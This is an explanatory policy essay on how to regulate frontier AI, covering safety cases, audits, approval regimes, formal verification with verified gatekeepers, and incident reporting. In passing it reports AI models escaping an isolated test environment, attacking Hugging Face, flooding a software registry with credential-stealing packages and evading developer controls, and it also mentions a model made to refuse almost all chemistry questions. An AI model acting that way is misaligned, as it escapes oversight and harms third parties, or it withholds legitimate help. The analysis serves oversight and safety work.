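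Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, concludes that performance standards can work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor the performance they require. A result that regulators can measure may also be too narrow. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) recounts how US regulators required medicine containers that children couldn't open. Companies complied, but adults struggled with the containers too, and many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, but endangered children and smaller adults.

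A limit on dangerous chemistry answers could backfire, as early child-resistant medicine bottles did. A developer could meet the limit by making its model refuse almost every chemistry question, and frustrated students might switch to a model with no safeguards. Regulators later required medicine bottles that children couldn't open but adults could. An AI standard would similarly need to test whether a model still answers harmless questions.

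Regulating for results can also make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, found that accountability fell short in building, food and nuclear regulation that focused on systems or results instead of prescribed actions. He warned of subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. This risk also applies to AI, where a regulator may depend on developers to explain what a good result is and how to measure it.

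### Making the case

When no single measurement can show that a product is safe, its maker can combine different kinds of evidence in an argument. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Other industries adopted them after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led critics to doubt that following design rules made companies assess safety thoroughly. In some industries, including nuclear power, a regulator must now approve the safety case before a company can build or operate a plant.

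Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must show that the developer followed its safety framework and explain why following it keeps risk acceptable. They also say that reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model on its website for a year. A very short safety case, with a reviewer's challenges, might look like this:

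| Part | What the developer writes | How a reviewer might challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not significantly increase anyone's chance of starting an epidemic | How large an increase is "significant"? |
| Argument | A novice must complete five laboratory steps. The fourth defeats almost everyone without expert help, and the model can't provide that help | Could a novice avoid the fourth step? |
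| Evidence | None of 40 novices completed a harmless version of the fourth step with the model's help | Did they have the best available tools, and could the true success rate still be 7%? |
| Scope | The case applies to this version of the model, on this website, for one year | What if someone steals the model or connects it to new software? |

Now suppose the reviewer discovers that a laboratory supplier will carry out the fourth step for anyone who pays. The trial result is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim, because a novice doesn't have to complete that step. The developer could show that the supplier screens its customers, add safeguards for the other four steps, or keep the model off the market.

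The scope matters because models and the tools around them change. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements in tools and prompting, as well as some further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new safety case.

Safety cases let developers use new methods without waiting for lawmakers to update a rule. They also make the regulator's job harder. An inspector can quickly check whether a company ran a required test, but judging a long technical argument takes expertise, and two inspectors may disagree. Parts of the case may be confidential, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the regulator accepted a weak argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

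Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the product goes out of service. In much of the work on AI, researchers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout their development, and tests are one part of the evidence for that.

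An AI developer could follow this advice by removing dangerous virology papers from the training data, recording why it chose that method, and then testing whether it worked. The comparison with engines is limited because an engineer chooses each part of an engine and knows what it does, while an AI developer chooses the data and training method and then has to find out what the model learned. Good early decisions are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine, so the case for a model's safety has to rely more on testing.

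Feakins and colleagues also want a named person or organization to decide whether to accept the residual risk. In Britain, that decision often depends on whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. But a developer could take every practicable precaution and still face a large risk. British safety regulators therefore also set upper limits on the risk they will tolerate, such as a risk of death of about one in 10,000 a year for members of the public. An AI safety case would need a similar limit, or a developer might justify releasing a dangerous model by arguing that it had done everything it reasonably could.

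### The Nimrod had a safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The danger came from design decisions made decades earlier.

The defence company BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod before the fire. The Ministry of Defence had accepted it, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. The inquiry found that the safety case had been the best chance to discover the danger, but that the people involved had assumed the plane was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified,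 yet presented the work as complete.

The Nimrod team started from the belief that the aircraft was safe, the reverse of the presumption Buhl and colleagues recommend, and produced a document to match. An AI developer with a release date and a popular previous model could easily do the same. If a law required a safety case and officials checked only that one existed, writing it would become another step to complete, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety".

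Some of the AI literature suggests that reviewers also read a "risk case", which sets out the best argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. That is a reason to be careful about how reviewers use risk cases, but it doesn't show that reading one alongside a safety case would be useless. Someone assigned to argue that the Nimrod was dangerous would have had a good reason to look closely at a hot duct near fuel.

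Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks that asking developers to argue for safety harms their reasoning, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers making a good safety case collect evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the objection only if developers are willing to record evidence against release as carefully as evidence for it.

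### What outside reviewers could find

QinetiQ's role shows that an independent reviewer isn't enough if the reviewer doesn't look closely or can't see the relevant information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how much an audit could have found.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
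|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually a few weeks, mainly using the model from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need more skilled testing, and anything the company hides |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and a partial view inside the system | Careless practices and selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
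| 3. High | Years, with full access to models and the power to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

At the first level of auditing, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. At the second, they rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

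A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion. Auditors with complete access could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, or that the company meets a weak standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI audits. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would face this problem directly, because they would have to judge adequacy.

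An accurate audit can also miss a company's most dangerous activity. A company might have a well-protected public model and an internal version with fewer safeguards and access to more of the company's systems. An audit of the public model could reveal little about the risks of the internal one. The company may also loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, and want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change.

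Auditors need access that companies have good reasons to restrict, because a leak could give rivals trade secrets or help criminals. They need a version of the model without safeguards to find out how much harm it could do if those safeguards failed. They may also need the model's weights, records of how the company used its computers, and minutes of the meetings that approved a release. To reduce the risk of leaks, auditors could work on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, as financial advisers do before some mergers. Alternatively, they could use secure computers that also stop the company from watching the tests and training its next model on the questions.

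Deciding who should pay the auditor is a harder problem. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire someone else next year, so the auditor may soften a criticism even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy, but say there is too little evidence to recommend one. Insurers have a financial reason to estimate risk accurately, but only up to the policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

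Rules from financial auditing may be hard to apply to an industry as small as frontier AI. Some require extra scrutiny when one client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm would need at least seven clients paying similar amounts to keep each below that figure, and only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Many experts also own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would let these experts help with an audit if they disclosed their holdings, but not lead an audit of a company in which they directly own shares.

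There are also too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised safety evaluation organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Money seems to be less of an obstacle. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the third and fourth. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of that revenue. Training enough auditors who understand both biology and language models will take longer than finding the money to pay them.

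### Who has to prove what

An audit may find serious problems without stopping a release. Under approval regulation, as *Certified Safe* (2024) defines it, a company can't legally sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

US drug regulation shows why the burden of proof matters. In 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they could start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days. A 1962 law extended this period to 180 days and required proof that a drug worked.

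The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a regulator accepts a one in 10,000 chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, and competent experts give estimates from one in 100 to one in 100,000. Neither the regulator nor the developer could prove its case, so the developer can release the model if the regulator must prove that it exceeds the limit, but not if the developer must prove that it meets the limit. Until tests become much better, who bears the burden of proof may affect more releases than the exact limit does.

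*Certified Safe* adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new types of aircraft. A developer planning to use more than a certain amount of computing power would need permission before training began. During training, the regulator would list what the model must achieve, and the developer would plan an experiment for each item. The developer would then carry out the experiments, and the regulator would check the results. An approved model would come with conditions on its use and continuing safety requirements. The proposal identifies five main difficulties:

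1. A company could use a model without approval, for instance inside its own offices, where outsiders might not notice.
2. The regulator would need a complete list of specific requirements that together make a model ready for release.
3. Someone would have to design a reliable experiment for each requirement.
4. A threshold based on computing power might not separate models that need approval from harmless ones.
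5. The process could slow useful innovation.

The second and third difficulties are the most serious obstacles to guaranteeing safety. If the list has a gap or an experiment is unreliable, the regulator may approve a dangerous model, much as New Zealand's councils certified houses that leaked. Inspectors and penalties could reduce the first difficulty, but they can't supply a missing experiment.

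Aviation's safety record is impressive but doesn't show that certification guarantees safety. *Certified Safe*, published in 2024, reports that US commercial aviation had only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft without understanding the danger of a flight-control system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. It had relied partly on Boeing employees to carry out checks on its behalf. A regulator with decades of experience and the power to refuse certification can still approve a dangerous design, especially if it depends on the manufacturer to explain how the product works.

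### When no one can show that a model is safe

Approval regulation could block a type of AI system indefinitely if no one can produce the required evidence. Buhl and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. This supports a simple argument for halting development:

1. A company should build a system only if it can show that the risk is acceptable.
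2. No company can show this for systems above some level of capability.
3. So no company should build such systems until someone can.

The argument applies to building a system as well as releasing it, because thieves could steal a finished model, or its developer could lose control of it, before anyone applied for permission to sell it. Whether the second premise is true depends heavily on the standard. If the limit is a one in ten million chance of mass deaths per year, probably no one can prove that today's most capable models meet it. If a company need only show that good tests found no serious danger, many models would pass. Supporters and opponents of a halt therefore both need to say what evidence would change their minds.

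A halt would also delay benefits, since capable models might speed up medical research or make dangerous work safer. Suppose a one-year halt would cost $500 billion in delayed benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the halt gave researchers time to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, it would prevent an expected loss of $600 billion and be worth the cost, but a reduction to only 8% would prevent an expected loss of $200 billion and would not. A high initial risk therefore doesn't justify a halt by itself, because the risk may be just as high when the halt ends. However, this calculation puts a price on deaths, and someone who thinks that no company may impose a 10% risk of catastrophe on other people would reject it.

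The length of the delay would depend on how regulators respond to uncertainty. Officials who approve a dangerous model can expect public blame, but few people will notice if a medicine goes undiscovered because a model was delayed. Regulators therefore have a reason to keep asking for more tests. A deadline would limit the delay, but if silence counted as approval, as it did under the 1938 drug law, a slow regulator could let a dangerous model through. Requiring officials to publish a decision and their reasons by a fixed date would put pressure on them without giving the company permission by default.

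Enforcement is probably the greatest obstacle to an international halt to AI development. Large data centres are hard to hide, but better training methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller facilities. A treaty proposed in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, would limit unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 advanced Nvidia H100 chips. Governments would also have to trust that their rivals weren't cheating. Brundage and colleagues suggest that verifying safety agreements between the United States and China might require audits at their fourth level, which they considered infeasible at the start of 2026. Until such audits are possible, a country that halts development can check its own companies far more reliably than foreign ones.

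## Proving safety mathematically

A regulator that can't get convincing evidence from tests could ask for a mathematical proof instead. Formal verification means stating exactly what a system must do and then proving that the system always does it. It comes closer than any other method to a perfect procedure, one that guarantees the right result.

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries. Even a 100-byte file has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions, so nobody can test a program on all of them. A proof can cover them all, just as we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding every pair.

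People don't have to read a proof to trust it, because a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq can compare each step with the rules of logic, using a small piece of code called a kernel. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's developers ran the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

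### A tank that can't overheat

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to give AI systems guarantees of this kind. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

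For example, a controller might heat a tank of chemicals under the specification that the temperature never exceeds 100°C. In the world model, the tank starts at 20°C, warms by at most 3°C a minute when the heater is on, and never warms when the heater is off. The thermometer is accurate to within 1°C. Once a minute, the controller reads the thermometer and runs the heater for the next minute only if the reading is 96°C or below.

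The verifier needs to show that a tank at or below 100 degrees will still be there a minute later. There are two cases:

- If the reading is 96 or below, the true temperature is at most 97. The heater adds at most 3 degrees, so the tank reaches at most 100.
- If the reading is above 96, the heater stays off and the tank gets no warmer.

Since the tank starts at 20 degrees, it stays within the limit for the first minute, therefore for the second, and so on forever. No amount of testing could establish that the tank will always stay within the limit.

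Now suppose corrosion makes the thermometer read 10 degrees too low. When the tank is at 106 degrees, the thermometer reads 96, so the controller turns the heater on and the temperature can climb to 109. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a thermometer accurate to within 1 degree, and the tank no longer has one. The tank could also overheat with a perfect thermometer if the chemicals reacted and produced heat.

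The specification can also be wrong. If the chemicals give off a poisonous gas at 80 degrees, the gas can poison the operators even when the controller keeps the tank below 100, as required.

Engineers can protect against some of these failures by assuming less. For example, they can allow for a thermometer that is wrong by up to 10 degrees by lowering the cut-off from 96 to 87, and the proof still works. But if the thermometer reads 10 degrees too high, the heating would then stop at 77 degrees, which may be too cool for the tank to be useful.

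### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Until recently, formal verification was too slow and expensive for most software. AI models were not much help even in mid-2025, when the best model on the Verina benchmark produced successful proofs for 3.6% of tasks with one attempt each, according to *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, and a person reading a thousand lines a day would need almost 500 years to read them.

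The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into precise statements and proved them for 239 entry points, the places where the tests call a library's code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what the proofs establish: for any input under 64 MB, the test program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code). That guarantee has several limits:

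| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points | Code in the same libraries that those tests don't reach |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors | Programs that do several things at once, and other processors |
| A mathematical model of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Hardware faults, and any way in which real Linux differs from the model |
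| Crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that no assertion catches |

An image decoder that turned every picture upside down could pass unless the original test checked orientation. Claude sometimes had to fix a bug before it could complete a proof, so in those cases the guarantee applies to the corrected code. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzing had missed bugs like this for years.

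The proofs concern the compiled code that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler can't undermine them. Other groups are extending this approach to other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a much more widely used design than RISC-V. Costs are also falling. According to Inc. Russia, an AI tool verified the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had previously taken three specialists five months.

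These are proofs about ordinary software. Claude wrote many of them, but they prove nothing about how Claude itself will behave.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Suppose a regulator approves a program only if a checker accepts a proof that the program meets its specification. If "dangerous" means "breaks the specification", the regulator will block every dangerous program (*h* = 1 in the earlier notation), barring a bug in the checker. That matters most for safety, but *k*, the rate of wrongful blocking, may still be above zero, because a program can meet its specification without anyone finding a proof. Claude failed to prove some of its targets, and Anthropic published the specifications for those too.

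A mathematical proof doesn't protect against errors in the specification. Vaughan (2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software written by an AI agent. The code passed all 49,280 checks that the proof system required, but the checks missed three defects. One was in FrodoKEM, an encryption method that comes in several sizes. The agent used an encoding that is correct only for the smallest size, and the formal conditions it had to satisfy matched its code instead of the published standard. An ordinary test comparing the program's output with known correct answers exposed the mistake. In another part of the software, the agent put two values in the wrong order when creating keys for secure remote logins, and every proof still passed.

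A proof can also depend on code that nobody has verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the code that Lean programs need to run. The Ethereum Foundation notes that before Lean's kernel checks a statement, other software translates it into the kernel's language. A bug in that software can't make the kernel accept a falsehood, but it could result in a valid proof of something other than what the programmer meant.

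*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. AI can also draft these, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that automating specifications could give developers a false sense of security. If the same AI writes the program and the specification, one misunderstanding can end up in both, as apparently happened with FrodoKEM.

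### Dickson's objections

Engineers can compare a specification for encryption with a written standard, but no such document exists for the physical world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things. Even with such rules, engineers would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. To prove that a new molecule won't harm anyone, for example, they would need to know what human cells contain and how the molecule interacts with them.

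*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, makes the same point about biology and estimates that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, conceding that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics.

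They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a system provably meets its specification in the model, and that at each step the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. Then the chance that the real system meets the specification for *n* steps is at least:

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

The tank's controller acts once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. If *ε* is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 59% chance of a year without overheating. Raising that to 99.9% would require an *ε* of about one in 525 million. The real tank may be much safer, since a small error in the model often does no harm. But the proof doesn't give a value for *ε*. Someone has to estimate it from experience with thermometers and chemicals, and ordinary testing is bad at showing that a failure is that rare.

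When people's behaviour is too unpredictable to assign probabilities to, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a range of possible behaviour and proving that the system is safe for all of it. A self-driving car's model could include pedestrians moving in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. The proof wouldn't depend on predicting what each pedestrian will do, but the car might have to drive very slowly past every crowded pavement, and it might still hit someone who ran faster than 3 metres a second.

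They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model simply makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because an engineer who knows that the proof requires a thermometer accurate to within 1 degree can install a second one and shut off the heater if the two differ by more than 2 degrees. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and the second thermometer won't reveal the error if both corrode in the same way.

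They also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, this would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This is a reasonable answer for an AI that plans to seize power. It is weaker for accidents and misuse, because someone can start an epidemic without being able to predict where it will spread. Even if such a model is possible, people might not be able to understand and check it.

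In a reply to Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, agreed with most of his specific points but drew different conclusions. Omohundro expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics, and expected the world to need stronger defences against more powerful adversaries. The first prediction has held up very well. But Dickson's main objection was about knowledge of the physical world, which a model still has to acquire however good it is at mathematics.

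Bridge building suggests that engineers can make a structure safe without understanding it completely. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas better engineering theory later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers use simplified models with generous safety margins, which work because the engineers know the main ways a bridge can fail. AI developers lack that knowledge about their systems, which must also withstand human attackers who search for weak points.

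### Narrow uses and gatekeepers

The proposal is most convincing for systems with a narrow job. Engineers already prove that some drones and robots will stay within a safe region or avoid collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a proof about how the AI works internally, so a small verified program can guard against unsafe actions by an AI that nobody understands.

To save energy, an AI model could decide when to use the tank's heater, while a simple gatekeeper program blocked the heater whenever the reading was above 96. The original proof would still hold however strangely the AI behaved, provided that it couldn't reach the heater another way. That condition is hard to meet, as was shown when OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated test environment. Verified software could make such escapes harder. In a US defence research programme, verified components withstood sustained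 attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

Gatekeeping a chatbot would be much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification forbidding "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model, because harm depends on facts outside the conversation. An answer about solvents may be useless to a student but give someone making a nerve agent the last step they were missing. Developers could instead verify that a chatbot never names a listed chemical, but that would be another proxy, and users could describe the chemicals without naming them.

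*Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, proposes banning artificial general intelligence unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds, as new drugs must. For now, such a law would probably halt its development. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified tools but argues that they can't replace work on the safety of general AI, because companies that built only narrow tools would be uncompetitive.

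The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards narrower uses. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, launched it in 2024 to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. ARIA (2025) said in November that it had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning part because it expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the necessary abilities soon.

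In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out the programme's revised plan as of May 2026. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help people and AI agents write and check proofs. It now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and is concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems may follow, though the programme is due to end in late 2027. The change postpones the most ambitious test of the idea, but it is not evidence that the mathematics failed.

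Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding ways for people to examine both. The program can then match its specification almost perfectly, but the specification will still capture the intended purpose imperfectly, and the model will still describe the world imperfectly. A regulator given a proof about the tank could leave the logic to a checker, but would still need a chemist to ask what happens at 80 degrees and an inspector to test the thermometer.

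## Acting after release: incident reports, revised rules and liability

An AI model can fail after release even if its developer followed every rule, just as a tank can overheat because its thermometer corroded a month after passing inspection. Preventing a repeat depends on someone noticing the fault, replacing the thermometer and inspecting such tanks more often. For AI, correction means using the failure to improve the model and the rules. Liability makes a company pay for harm it caused, which compensates the victims and gives the company a reason to prevent harm.

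### From a wrong dose to a better rule

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI model to answer customers' questions. Before release, the developer asked the model 500 questions about children's medicines, as the rules required, and it answered them all correctly. Some parents nevertheless get answers that recommend far too much painkiller. Correcting this could take five steps:

1. Detection: a pharmacist notices a wrong dose.
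2. Reporting: the pharmacy tells the developer, and the developer tells a regulator.
3. Investigation: engineers discover that the model sometimes reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, which makes the dose 2.2 times too high. All 500 test questions used kilograms.
4. Revision: the developer fixes the model, and the regulator requires every developer to test both units.
5. Withdrawal, if necessary: the developer restores an older version until the fix is ready.

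Real use can expose failures that are too rare for tests to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten million requests and receives 100 million requests a day, it will give about ten such answers a day.

But someone has to notice it. If each failure independently has a probability *q* of leading to a report, the expected number of failures up to and including the first reported one is:

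1/*q*

If people report only 1% of failures, about 100 will happen before the developer hears of one, however popular the model is. A popular model reaches its hundredth failure sooner, after about ten days in this example.

### What monitoring misses

Better monitoring raises *q*, but people who monitor AI models say they lack good methods. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". The study draws on NIST's 2025 workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers.

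Some participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, or what to do when monitoring turned up something odd. Each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers. Newspapers would probably never report a wrong dose that made one child ill.

Knowledge about a failure is also often split between companies. In the pharmacy example, the pharmacy may know that a child became ill but can't examine the model, and the developer, which can, may never learn of the illness. The conversation logs would help connect the illness to the model's behavior, but they contain medical details, so privacy law or a contract may prevent the pharmacy from sharing them.

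Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) cite the NIST study as evidence that far more attention and money go into testing before release than into monitoring afterwards. The study doesn't fully support this claim, because it collected experts' views and published examples but didn't measure how much monitoring companies do, and some may do more than they disclose. Still, if specialists don't agree on what good monitoring is, a developer could comply with a duty to monitor by installing a system that detects very few problems.

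### Learning from near misses

A company that detects a failure and fixes it quietly leaves other developers exposed to the same problem. Reporting duties should prevent this, but they miss many informative incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, but its interpretation doesn't bind companies or courts. OpenAI told European regulators about its models' attack on Hugging Face, but did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

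In California, a developer must report losing control of a model only if someone is injured or dies. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that the state require reports whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would also report near misses. A model that nearly escapes from a test environment can reveal the same weakness as one that succeeds, with much less harm.

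An incident report also has to lead to action. California's law requires only a short description of the incident and doesn't let the state's emergency services office demand a technical investigation. The office can share reports with other parts of government but not with other developers that have the same problem. Under the Institute's proposals, the office could compel records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate and send confidential alerts to other companies. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years.

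Companies may still hesitate to report embarrassing failures. Aviation regulators deal with this by protecting people who report certain mistakes from penalties, and the Institute suggests that the EU could do something similar for AI. Such protection should cover only regulatory penalties. If a developer promptly reports that its model broke into another company's database, the report is useful, but it would be unfair to make the other company pay to repair its own systems.

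### Tests with expiry dates

The obvious revision in the pharmacy example is to add test questions in pounds. Gasser and colleagues want overseers to also ask why the original test had seemed adequate. They call this "double-loop learning", a term borrowed from the management theorist Chris Argyris. In single-loop learning, overseers would replace the failed test without questioning the assumptions behind it. An investigator might find, for example, that a few European doctors wrote all 500 questions. The test would then probably have other gaps that the pounds mistake didn't expose, such as a lack of American brand names.

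Under the proposal, overseers would regularly check whether each test still measured the danger it was meant to. Warning signs include a sudden rise to near-perfect scores and a model that keeps improving on the test but not in real use. Overseers would use several measures at once, and evaluators with different incentives, so that a single flaw or interest would be less likely to decide the result. Every major set of tests would expire unless someone showed that it still worked.

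Without an expiry date, an outdated rule stays in force until someone persuades officials to change it. The lifeboat table of 1894 was still in force when the *Titanic* sailed 18 years later. With an expiry date, those who want to keep the rule must persuade officials to renew it. But lawmakers have to decide what happens when a test lapses before its replacement is ready. If developers can release models without any test, the expiry date has made things worse. If they must wait, a slow regulator could delay every release. Starting the review several months before the test expires would make both problems less likely.

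Gasser and colleagues favour "procedural specification rather than defined metrics". Their example is an online platform whose AI learns to show people divisive content because it keeps them engaged. The platform would regularly bring together its engineers, independent researchers and affected users to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure, instead of checking whether engagement has risen. In Rawls's terms, this is still an imperfect procedure, because the harm exists whether or not the group finds it.

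This approach makes it easier to abandon a bad measure, but harder to show that a company did something wrong. A platform could hold the meeting, write down everyone's concerns and change nothing, without missing any numerical target. For severe risks, regulators could use such a process to choose the tests while keeping a fixed limit on harm.

The FRONTIER Act would write some revision into law. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a verification organization would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. King, a supporter at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. But King also points out that the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. The threshold will need to be lowered as training becomes more efficient.

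### Failures that can't be corrected

Correction works for the wrong doses because each one harms a single child and the next mistake is similar. Even with perfect monitoring (*q* = 1), one failure happens before the first report. Correction can therefore reduce how often a failure recurs, but it can't guarantee that the first one is survivable.

Smaller failures sometimes give warning of larger ones. The break-ins during hacking tests in 2026 did limited damage, and they led the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic to change how they run such tests. But a small failure gives useful warning only if it shares a cause with the large one. Studying those break-ins, for example, might not show whether a model can help someone design a virus.

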